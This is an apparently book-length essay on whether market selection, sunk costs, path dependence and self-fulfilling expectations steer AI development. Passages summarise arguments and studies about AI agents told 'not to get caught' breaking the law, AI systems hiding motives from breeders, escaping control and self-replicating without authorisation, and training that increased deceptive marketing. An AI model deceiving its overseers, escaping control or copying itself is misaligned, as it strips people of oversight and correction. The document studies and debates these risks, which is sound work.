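In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter added an account of what firms pass on. In their account, firms mostly follow routines, such as a usual way of setting prices or budgeting for research. Profitable firms expand, which makes their routines more common in the industry. Firms that do badly search for better routines, often by copying. That search is deliberate, so the theory already combines selection with planning, and the balance between the two matters a lot for AI.

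### Two labs that never change

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for selection in 1970. Members of a population must vary, they must pass on their differences, and some variants must survive and reproduce better than others. In a market, growth can take the place of reproduction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful lab and a fast lab start at the same size. The careful lab grows by a factor of 1.2 each year and the fast lab by a factor of 1.8, and neither changes how it works.

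| Year | Careful lab's size | Fast lab's size | Fast lab's share | Market growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.50-fold |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 60% | 1.56-fold |
| 2 | 1.44 | 3.24 | 69% | 1.62-fold |
| 3 | 1.73 | 5.83 | 77% | 1.66-fold |

After three years the fast lab has 77 per cent of the market. The market as a whole grows faster every year, though each lab's growth rate stays the same.

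An equation that George Price published in 1970 says how quickly this happens. If members pass on a trait unchanged, then

change in the average trait = covariance of growth and the trait ÷ average growth.

The covariance measures how much the trait and growth vary together. Here the trait is the growth rate, so the covariance is the variance of the growth rate. Both labs' growth rates start 0.3 away from the average of 1.5, so the variance is 0.3² = 0.09 and the average rises by 0.09/1.5 = 0.06 in the first year, from 1.50 to 1.56. As the careful lab's share shrinks, the variance falls and the average rises more slowly. It stops rising when all the labs are alike, even if some untried way of working would have been even better.

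Selection only spreads whatever makes labs grow. If hospitals and banks paid enough extra for careful work, the two labs' growth rates would swap and the careful lab would end up with 77 per cent. So anyone who thinks selection steers AI toward capability has to show that capability makes labs grow faster.

The example does only moderately well on the compensation check. If a regulator halved the fast lab's size at the end of year three, its share would drop from 77 to 63 per cent. A year later it would be 72 per cent instead of 84. Selection would still push the share towards 100 per cent, but it would always be about 1.7 years behind where it would have been. The result of the substitution check depends on newcomers. If the regulator closed the fast lab for good, the market would stay careful until someone founded another fast one.

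### Agents that nobody told the rules

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced selection of this kind in a population of AI agents. Each run began with 20 agents, all using the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

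Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors were free, but each token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote cost 1. The experimenters removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation".

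Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents which market they were in, how payment worked or that they could go bankrupt. The agents got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so none of them could have been scheming to survive.

The experimenters also ran a neutral condition without money. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. This isolates the effect of rewriting, since a model that repeatedly rewrites a prompt may push it in some direction even without selection. They ran each condition ten times.

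| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens charged for | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The payment rules explain why the two markets went in opposite directions. Where errors cost 500, an agent needed 80 per cent accuracy to break even, and the starting agents, at 37 per cent, lost 215 a round on average. Where tokens cost 1 each, an agent had to keep its answer to 100 tokens to break even, and the starting agents, at 309, lost 209 a round. The starting agents therefore lost about the same amount in both markets, but different agents survived. Late prompts in the first market included "Double-check your calculations", and those in the second included "You are a silent calculator".

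Even without selection, accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, compared with 57 points where errors were fined. With only ten runs, the neutral rise could be chance. If it wasn't, as much as half of the improvement in the first market may have come from the model's habit of writing more elaborate instructions. The final gap between 94 and 67 per cent is still statistically significant. The token market is clearer evidence of selection's effect, because selection there moved the population against the direction in which rewriting seemed to be moving it.

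Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though nobody there paid for wrong answers. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, and across all 1,751 agents the correlation between accuracy and tokens used was 0.82. Charging for tokens therefore removed agents that showed their working, which also tended to be the more accurate ones. Biologists use the term "correlated traits" for traits that change together because they share a cause. This may be the experiment's most useful idea for thinking about AI development. If labs that release early grow faster and also tend to test less, testing will decline across the industry even if no customer wanted less of it.

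Pilgrim and colleagues picked a correlation they already knew about and tuned some of the settings in a pilot. They used one model, and their agents never traded or communicated. The experiment therefore shows that selection can produce an unpriced outcome, but provides little evidence of how often this happens in real markets. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that agents this bad seem less likely to succeed where someone checks their work.

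The result also bears on the check of whether a proposed goal predicts better than the members' own aims. A forecaster who had read only the opening prompts would have expected 20 agents trying to get sums right. A forecaster who assumed the population was moving toward short answers would have done much better. By the last round, forecasts based on the agents' prompts would have been closer to those based on the population's direction, because the survivors' prompts told them to skip the reasoning. Those prompts explained what each agent did, but only selection explained why the agents that had them were the ones left.

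### Training on whatever wins

Developers deliberately use a form of selection when they train a model on outputs that people prefer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated readers, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most readers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the readers thought of both versions. Finally, a separate model checked for false or harmful content.

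Harmful content became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons, though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts after training by the second method. The trained model won 57.5 per cent of contests against the untrained one. Most of the other rates also stayed low in absolute terms.

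But winning and misleading were only loosely linked. After training with the first method, Qwen's sales pitches won hardly more often, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent. With the second method, Llama's social media posts became more popular while disinformation in them fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. El and Zou summarise the sales results as a 6.3 per cent gain alongside 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, but this pairs the better sales result of one training method with the worse deception result of the other.

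Human buyers preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the untrained model's in 56 per cent of 925 choices. A company could therefore profit from this sort of training and get more false claims as a by-product. But someone at the company would have chosen popularity as the target, so the false claims would be a side effect of a chosen goal, not evidence that a goal had emerged by itself.

### Wild AI and tame AI

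*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies selection to AI systems on a much larger scale. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning they will further their own interests with little regard for people.

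Hendrycks illustrates this with companies that give their AI agents goals and constraints. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will generally do better. Rivals of the less responsible company copy its approach or lose business. As companies come to trust such agents, they drop their checks one by one, and AI systems eventually develop their own successors far faster than people could follow.

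More options help an agent only if it uses them well, and they may put customers off. A bank might pay extra for an agent that can't cheat, because that agent couldn't cheat the bank either. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where customers can't see an agent's constraints and courts rarely catch violations.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that selection doesn't always produce selfishness. They point out that Lewontin's three conditions apply to dog breeding as much as to wolves, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. AI companies likewise decide which models to release, copy and retire, so Boudry and Friederich think of today's AI as domesticated. They don't think this makes it safe, since an army could breed AI for lethality, as people have bred fighting dogs. They argue that the result depends on what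 the breeders want, and that only blind selection, where no one controls reproduction, generally tends to produce selfishness.

A clever AI system might see what its breeders were looking for and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain, since an AI system with no selfish motives would have nothing to hide. They do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

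Two evolutionary biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute in April 2026 with a paper on "evolvable AI". The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the researchers' reason for thinking that breeding AI is riskier than breeding cattle. Farmers selected for traits that had no effect on their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which makes a system better at deceiving people and escaping. Unless control is perfect, attempts to control reproduction also favour whatever escapes them, much as antibiotics favour resistant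 bacteria.

That last argument describes a stronger kind of steering than the two-lab market does, because the disturbance itself causes the response. Similarly, if a licensing requirement slowed only law-abiding labs, their customers would move to labs that evaded it.

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomed the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but thought the ecosystem scenario was further off than the paper suggested. Boudry made the same case in a letter to the journal. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), arguing that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because testers can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. *Reply to Boudry* also cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses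 in other computers. It acknowledged that evolution had not produced this ability, but argued that the ability opened a route to uncontrolled evolution and that governments should act before the danger was obvious.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answered that breeders have nearly always judged animals by outward traits, and that excessive caution also does harm, as opposition to nuclear power did. The main disagreement was about deception. A moth's false eyespots serve its genes because moths with better eyespots leave more offspring. Boudry sees no similar feedback for a deployed language model, because how well it deceives people doesn't affect its future copies.

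This seems right about most deployed models but hasty about training. In El and Zou's experiment, misleading pitches that won became training material, which made the model more likely to write misleading pitches. This loop makes a habit more common within a model without giving the model a stake in its own survival, so it falls well short of what Hendrycks fears. The token market also partly supports Müller and colleagues, because it was a breeder scenario, with rules written by people, and it still produced agents that were useless at their job, though they weren't selfish either.

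The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Boudry endorses the proposal to ban releasing self-replicating AI agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

This dispute is mostly about what AI systems may become, not where the field is heading now. People still decide which models to build and copy, so if selection already steers AI development, it must do so mainly by acting on labs and the ways they work.

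### Few labs, long lives and foresight

Labs have failed and been replaced too rarely for selection among them to have much effect. In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, about two of the 20 agents went bankrupt each round, or about 50 in a run, so the population turned over roughly two and a half times. The equivalent for the four biggest frontier labs would be ten bankruptcies, each followed by a new lab modelled on a successful one, and nothing like that has happened. Luck also matters a lot with so few labs, because one lawsuit or one very good research team could outweigh any general advantage of being fast.

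As the growth example shows, selection can work without any lab going out of business. After ten years the careful lab would have less than 2 per cent of the market, yet it would be six times its original size and still able to pay its staff. Because selection is slow, its managers would have noticed the trend long before then and had time to think about it. If they copied the fast lab after the first year, the whole market would grow 1.8-fold a year from then on. With selection alone, the market's growth rate would still be slightly below that after ten years.

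Boudry and Friederich also argue that copying between companies weakens the analogy with natural selection. Animals inherit mainly from their parents, so biologists can trace lines of descent. Companies borrow from any competitor whose product they can study, which makes their lines of descent harder to trace. In Amodei's story about recruits, for example, Anthropic's practices could have spread to rivals without any lab shrinking.

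Price's equation has a second term for changes that members make to themselves, so it can be used to measure how much of a trend is due to selection. Suppose two labs of equal size spend 20 and 10 per cent of their budgets on safety, an average of 15. A year later the market average is 11. The table gives three histories that would produce this fall.

| | Careful lab: market share, safety spending | Fast lab: market share, safety spending | Average |
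|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50%, 20% | 50%, 10% | 15% |
| Selection only | 10%, 20% | 90%, 10% | 11% |
| Deliberate change only | 50%, 14% | 50%, 8% | 11% |
| Some of each | 40%, 14% | 60%, 9% | 11% |

In the last row, if the labs had kept their old budgets, the shift in market share would have lowered the average only from 15 to 14. Selection therefore accounts for one point of the fall and the managers' cuts for the other three. An outsider who had figures on real labs' revenue and safety spending could do the same calculation, though labs have little reason to publish their safety spending.

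Reformers would need to know whether safety budgets are shrinking because of selection or because of managers' own decisions. If managers are choosing to make the cuts, they can also respond to a law before it comes into force, or sign an agreement because they foresee where the race leads. If selection alone is responsible, persuading one manager to be careful only shrinks that manager's lab.

Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear power to argue that safety can improve under competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures revealed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy, so selection in the full sense favoured caution there. Regulation and better engineering account for much of the remaining improvement in safety. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, because engineers know the specific ways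 a reactor can fail, while AI could cause harm in many ways that no one has listed.

Selection is probably much stronger inside labs, where researchers try many variations on a training method and quickly drop the ones that score poorly. This is selective breeding, because people choose what the scores measure. It can still produce traits nobody chose if the methods that score best also produce models that are harder to understand.

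Selection may also affect who works at labs. Someone who thinks frontier AI should not exist is unlikely to apply for a job building it, and people who come to think so may leave. The remaining staff would then be keener on advancing AI capabilities than the wider profession, even if none of them had changed their minds. This would be a fairly ordinary cause of the field's direction, acting in the present, and surveys of people who join and leave labs could test for it.

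So far, deliberate adaptation seems to explain what frontier labs have done better than selection does. Selection acts indirectly, by putting a lab at a disadvantage if it ignores what is working for its rivals.

### When selection gives a group a goal

Even strong selection among labs would not necessarily give the field a goal. Biologists have had a similar argument about animals, since many of them describe an ant colony as if it had its own purposes. In *Capturing the superorganism* (2009), Gardner and Grafen separate two ideas that people often confuse. Group selection is a change in gene frequencies because some groups do better than others. Group adaptation means that a group's features are suited to the group's success, as an eye is suited to seeing.

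Using Price's equation, Gardner and Grafen divide selection into two parts:

total selection = selection between groups + average selection within groups.

They then describe each group as an agent that chooses its features to maximise the number of its descendants, and ask whether selection supports that description. They test six links between selection and the description. One is that if every group is doing as well as it can, no new gene can spread. Another, in the opposite direction, is that if selection has nothing left to act on, every group must be doing as well as it can.

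All six links hold for groups of genetically identical members. If members differ but cannot compete with one another at all, four of the six hold, and selection can stop improving the groups before they reach their best. In the general case, where members differ and compete, none of the links holds. Gardner and Grafen conclude that even policing, in which members of a group suppress one another's selfishness, isn't a group adaptation. This makes sense, because a group that still needs policing has not yet met the condition.

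*A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extended the theory to insect colonies with a single queen. The workers never reproduce, so no selection takes place within the colony. When the queen's genes alone determine how the colony develops and behaves, all six links hold, and biologists can reasonably treat the colony as having a goal.

AI development is close to the opposite case. Its labs differ, and they compete for customers, staff and chips. There is also only one field, so the equation's term for selection between groups is zero. In the growth example, the whole rise from 1.50 to 1.56 came from selection within the group. That kind of selection can fill the field with labs that are good at growing, but it doesn't adapt the field as a whole to any goal of its own. It could even leave the field worse off, for example if only reckless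 labs survived.

The philosopher Samir Okasha reaches a compatible view in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He thinks biologists may treat an organism as an agent with goals if it has unity of purpose, meaning its parts evolved to serve a single overall end. An organism whose genes work against one another lacks some of this unity, as does a group of rivals. In an earlier paper, *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* (2012), Okasha and Cédric Paternotte re-examined Gardner and Grafen's conditions and found two ways of understanding the links between selection and optimisation, with different implications. The boundary is therefore less settled than a count of six links suggests, but labs that compete for the same customers fall far short of it on either understanding.

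Okasha also distinguishes treating an evolved creature as an agent from treating evolution itself as one, as people do when they talk about what Mother Nature wants. He is more sceptical of the second, partly because selection doesn't always maximise anything. When a variant's success depends on which others are common, a population can keep cycling through the same variants, like the imitator and the innovator that kept switching research methods. People who say "AI development wants more capability" are usually treating evolution as an agent in this second sense, because they attribute a preference to the process that selects among labs.

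A single lab comes closer to meeting the conditions. It has rivals, its managers limit competition among its staff, and shares in the company give employees a stake in its success. If a government merged its country's labs into one project, that project would meet the same conditions at the national level and compete with other nations' projects. Even then, there would be only a few projects and no successive generations of them, and the plans of the people in charge would explain most of what each one did.

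## Checking whether money, institutions and expectations hold the course

People often carry on with a plan after their reasons for it have weakened. They may already have paid for most of it or given up the alternatives, or they may think everyone else will carry on anyway. Any of these could keep AI development going in the same direction for years, even if the race between labs eased.

### Money already spent

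Suppose a company starts building a data centre that will cost 100, and expects it to earn 150. After the company has spent 60, new forecasts suggest that the data centre will earn only 50. Finishing would cost another 40 and bring in 50, so the company finishes. The 60 is a sunk cost, meaning money the company can't recover. Sunk costs can lead a company to finish a project, but they give it no reason to start another one, which would cost 100 to earn 50.

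The American historian Thomas Hughes described a broader effect, which he called technological momentum, in *Networks of Power* (1983), a study of how electricity spread through Western societies between 1880 and 1930. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a large technology becomes hard to displace once engineers have specialised in it, factories make its parts, and banks and investors depend on its success. Professional societies, universities and government agencies add to the momentum. A company can write off a bad data centre faster than its engineers can become experts in something else.

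AI has money behind it. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts planned 2026 capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the United States is spending about 2.5 per cent of its GDP, or $840 billion a year, on data centres and the equipment inside them. The two totals are close partly by chance, since the companies also build abroad and spend on things other than AI. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection of $10.3 trillion in spending from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.63 per cent of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took.

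Sunk costs explain little of this. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about a quarter of all the capital spending in their history. In January they expected to spend at least $640 billion over the year, and by October they expected $720–740 billion. Only Microsoft trimmed its plans that autumn, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers were late. Companies merely finishing what they had started would not keep enlarging their plans. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so AI companies have to keep deciding to buy more, whereas a railway can use the same route for a century.

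A better explanation is that they expect customers. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), attributes the investment to current and expected demand for AI services. Because most American firms were using AI lightly or not at all, much of that demand is still in the future.

The way companies pay for all this may be building momentum. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and some are turning to lenders and investors. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing in history, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The share price briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. People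 who buy shares at that price expect enormous growth, and a chief executive who slowed the company down would disappoint them. Karpf argued in September that Amodei's worries about AI were genuine but took "a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since they had not led him to delay the listing.

Investors can also refuse to fund a lab. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion when it found less interest than it expected. Investors who turn down one lab and pay a record sum for another are still judging what they will get back, whereas momentum would mean that they kept paying after they had stopped believing in the returns.

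Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to test the concern that a government could not risk letting the boom end. The building boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because the country imports most of the equipment, and the rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. In the model, reversing both would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which is far from a recession. Furman cautions that this is only one model. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the companies' growing debts could spread any losses much further.

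An end to the AI boom might do more political than economic damage. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American shares since ChatGPT launched in 2022. Anyone with a pension invested in those companies has some interest in the boom continuing, whatever they think of AI.

### Early choices

Path dependence means that early choices make later alternatives difficult or unlikely. The essay *Momentum* gives the example of cars in America. After people took to driving, developers built distant suburbs and cities dismantled their public transport. Many residents now need a car whether they like driving or not.

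W. Brian Arthur analysed how this happens in "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989). A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Suppose half of all customers prefer technology A by 3 points and the other half prefer B by 3. Each customer also adds 1 point to the technology they choose, because wider use attracts more tools and trained staff. At first everyone buys their favourite. But if the order in which customers arrive happens to put A 4 customers ahead, even people who prefer B will choose A, and A will win every customer from then on.

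An even simpler model is an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball drawn is red, the chance that the second is also red is two-thirds. After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and every number of red balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely. By then the proportions have nearly settled, since one more ball changes them by less than a percentage point.

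The urn also shows why timing matters to a reformer. Adding ten extra blue balls at the start would raise blue's expected final share from 50 to 92 per cent. Adding them when the urn held 90 red balls and 10 blue ones would raise it only from 10 to 18 per cent.

Nobody chooses where the urn ends up, but it has no goal either. Nagel looked for systems that reach the same end from different starting points, and the urn's outcome varies even when it starts with the same contents.

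The usual real example is the QWERTY keyboard, which outlasted the Dvorak layout that its inventor promoted as faster. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was poor. A technology may last simply because it is good enough.

Sara Hooker applied this kind of reasoning to AI research in "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), arguing that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the best one. Researchers had most of the basic methods for training neural networks by the 1980s, but the methods became fully practical only with graphics chips, which engineers had designed for video games. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same job with two processor cores and four graphics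 chips. Chipmakers now design their products around the networks that won, so ideas that need a different kind of chip are harder to try.

This helps explain why nearly all labs train similar models, but not why they do it so fast. It could even slow progress if a better method exists but nobody has the right chips for it. If the field were steering toward capability, it should eventually abandon a method that had stopped producing progress. AI researchers did abandon many older methods for neural networks after 2012, but only once chips built for another purpose had made such networks cheap to train.

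### Beliefs that come true because people hold them

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In Merton's example, depositors hear a false rumour that a healthy bank is failing. They all withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

Moore's law worked partly in this way. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and machines from many suppliers, who have to start work years ahead. Moore's prediction gave them a common date to aim for, and from the 1990s the industry published detailed roadmaps of what had to improve by when. Suppliers had reason to keep to the schedule, because they would lose their customers if they finished late and have nobody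 to sell to if they finished much too early.

Belief in steady progress helped keep chips improving on schedule for decades only because smaller transistors really were cheaper and faster. When shrinking them became much harder, the pace slipped, and the industry published the last of its international roadmaps in 2016, although people still wanted faster chips. Investors and chip suppliers may now be using AI labs' charts of past progress as a similar timetable. If so, progress could stay on schedule for a while because everyone has planned around it, but only until better models became too hard to build.

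A belief about a rival can have the same effect. In RAND's model of two countries, with the cost of accelerating set at 5, a country does better on average by accelerating if it thinks its rival is more than 20 per cent likely to do so. Two countries that each put the chance at 30 per cent would both accelerate, and each would conclude that its worry had been justified.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has warned about this for years. "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018), which he wrote with Stephen Cave, argues that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it discourages cooperation and makes caution look like weakness. His "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) questions whether China was racing the United States to AGI at all, since Chinese policy seemed to put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. Outsiders can't easily know what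 a government is planning in secret, and a false story about a race could give China a reason to join one. But people could remove the cause he identifies by finding out more about each other.

Better information doesn't always stop a project. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else stayed, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. This looks partly like momentum, but the war against Japan also gave the government a reason to continue.

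### Gradual disempowerment

Expectations also influence what people learn to do. If students and employers expect AI to take over some kind of work, they will invest less in training for it. Companies may then need AI because too few people have the skills. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment. It is part of the paper's argument that humanity could gradually lose control of its institutions without any AI system trying to seize power.

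Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. About 60 per cent of US GDP pays for labour, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies have had limits, because they tended to disappear along with the communities they ruined. If AI did most of the work, governing and communicating, these protections would weaken together. The paper compares the result to states that depend on oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens.

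A healthy institution can correct an unhealthy one, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence works in both directions. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to affect both public policy and public opinion. Corrections can also move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to support everyone, people will depend on the government instead of employers. They will need more power over the government but have less, because it will no longer need their taxes.

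Of the four readings, drift fits most of this best. The loops amplify a change that has already begun, and Kulveit and colleagues write of systems drifting away from human interests. The argument about corrections comes closer to steering, because it implies that human control would keep shrinking even after people pushed back. So far there is little sign of the first step in national statistics. In an analysis mostly finished in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effects on the American labour market were small and somewhat mixed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, which would reveal the start of the process before many people lost their jobs.

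The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that this seems unlikely if developers learn to make each AI system do what its user intends without much extra cost. People could then ask their own AI systems how to stay in control. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that such methods would not be enough, because competition could still move power away from people even if each system served its user faithfully. In a later essay, "Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches" (2025), Kulveit complained that people who discuss the problem tend to hide the difficult part by trusting the state to fix the economy, then trusting something else to fix the state.

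Greenblatt's objection seems strong for people who own a lot and can afford good advice, but weaker for people who have already lost their bargaining power. The comparison with oil states is also less bleak than it sounds. Norway has earned huge sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. But Norwegians still do most of Norway's work, so its example doesn't test the full scenario.

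### Is the future of AI already written?

Kulveit and colleagues want to stop the process they describe, but Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) think nobody can. *The future of AI is already written* compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water will reach the valley floor. In their view, physical limits and economic incentives ensure that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever it decides. They conclude that AI will inevitably take over whole jobs, because machines that need no human help will outcompete tools that do. They founded a company, Mechanize, to bring this about, and their essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs there.

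Barnett and colleagues' best evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to make the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office on the same day in 1876 with almost identical telephone designs. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton, who thought that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining. They also point out that the Spanish who reached Mexico in 1519 found irrigated fields, street grids, tax officials and a standing army, although the two civilisations had been separated for more than 10,000 years.

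Their example from AI is GPT-4. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

This is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. Without Bell, Americans would very probably have had Gray's telephone. But a list of simultaneous inventions omits anything that nobody invented, so it can't show how often people leave a possible technology alone. Simultaneous inventors also tend to respond to the same incentives. Bell and Gray were both looking for ways to send several telegraph messages along one wire, which telegraph companies badly wanted. If the companies had wanted something else, both men might have worked on that instead.

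A technology can also be inevitable without its date being fixed. Suppose four labs are looking for the same method. Each would take four years on average if it worked alone, and has the same chance of success every month, however long it has been looking. On average, the first lab succeeds after one year. If one lab drops out, the average wait rises to 16 months. If all four stay but work slowly enough to halve their monthly chance, the average wait rises to two years. The method still arrives in every case, but the slowdown by all four labs gives people an extra year, on average, to prepare for it.

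Barnett and colleagues partly accept this, since they concede that delay may be possible and describe the real choice as whether to speed up automation or wait for others to do it. Their argument is therefore mainly about direction, whereas the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for a change of speed.

Even when inventors converge, societies can use the same invention very differently. Hughes found that Chicago and Berlin each built a few large power stations in the city centre, while London had many small ones because its local authorities guarded their independence. The blog post *technological inevitability* (2008) argues that Chicago's grain elevators and futures market were one of several arrangements that would have worked about equally well. The people of ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but had no wheeled carts, probably because they had no animals to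 pull them.

In *Technocalvinism*, published by the Cosmos Institute, Drago replies to Barnett and colleagues that their belief is closer to faith than to law. Drago wants developers to build an AI equivalent of renewable energy, meaning powerful AI that keeps people in charge. The comparison is encouraging. *Momentum* used centralised electricity generation as an example of a system that persisted even as solar power was becoming a good alternative. Governments have since subsidised solar panels until they became cheap, and solar now provides more new generating capacity worldwide than any other source. But the subsidies worked because solar electricity is as useful as electricity from coal. It is less clear that AI that keeps people involved can do everything fully automated AI can.

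Barnett and colleagues call economic incentives unavoidable, while Karpf thinks laws help create them. Karpf notes that bank supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose severe fines.

### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argued in "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI" (2022) that restraint is much more common than people in AI tend to assume. One of her examples is a vaccine against group A streptococcus. American regulators did not allow human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the bacterium was killing about half a million people a year. The ban was probably a mistake, but it shows that a rule can hold back a valuable technology for decades.

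Barnett and colleagues find human cloning the hardest case to explain. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since, even though the United States has no federal law against it. They argue that a country would have to wait decades for any advantage from cloning. They are right that this makes cloning a poor comparison for AI, since a better AI model can bring in revenue within weeks.

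Supersonic airliners had paying customers. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, mainly because of the noise. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it used so much fuel that few airlines wanted it. An observer in 1965 might have concluded that aviation's goal was speed, yet airliners today are no faster than those of the 1960s. The case is a good reason not to assume that a trend will continue, although economics did at least as much as restraint to end this one.

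Politics can hold back a technology when a substitute exists, as it did with nuclear power. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and the United States about a fifth, although both had the technology. Barnett and colleagues point out that countries without reactors could burn coal or gas instead. Restraint weakened when demand for electricity rose. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, next to the one that melted down in 1979, to help power its data centres.

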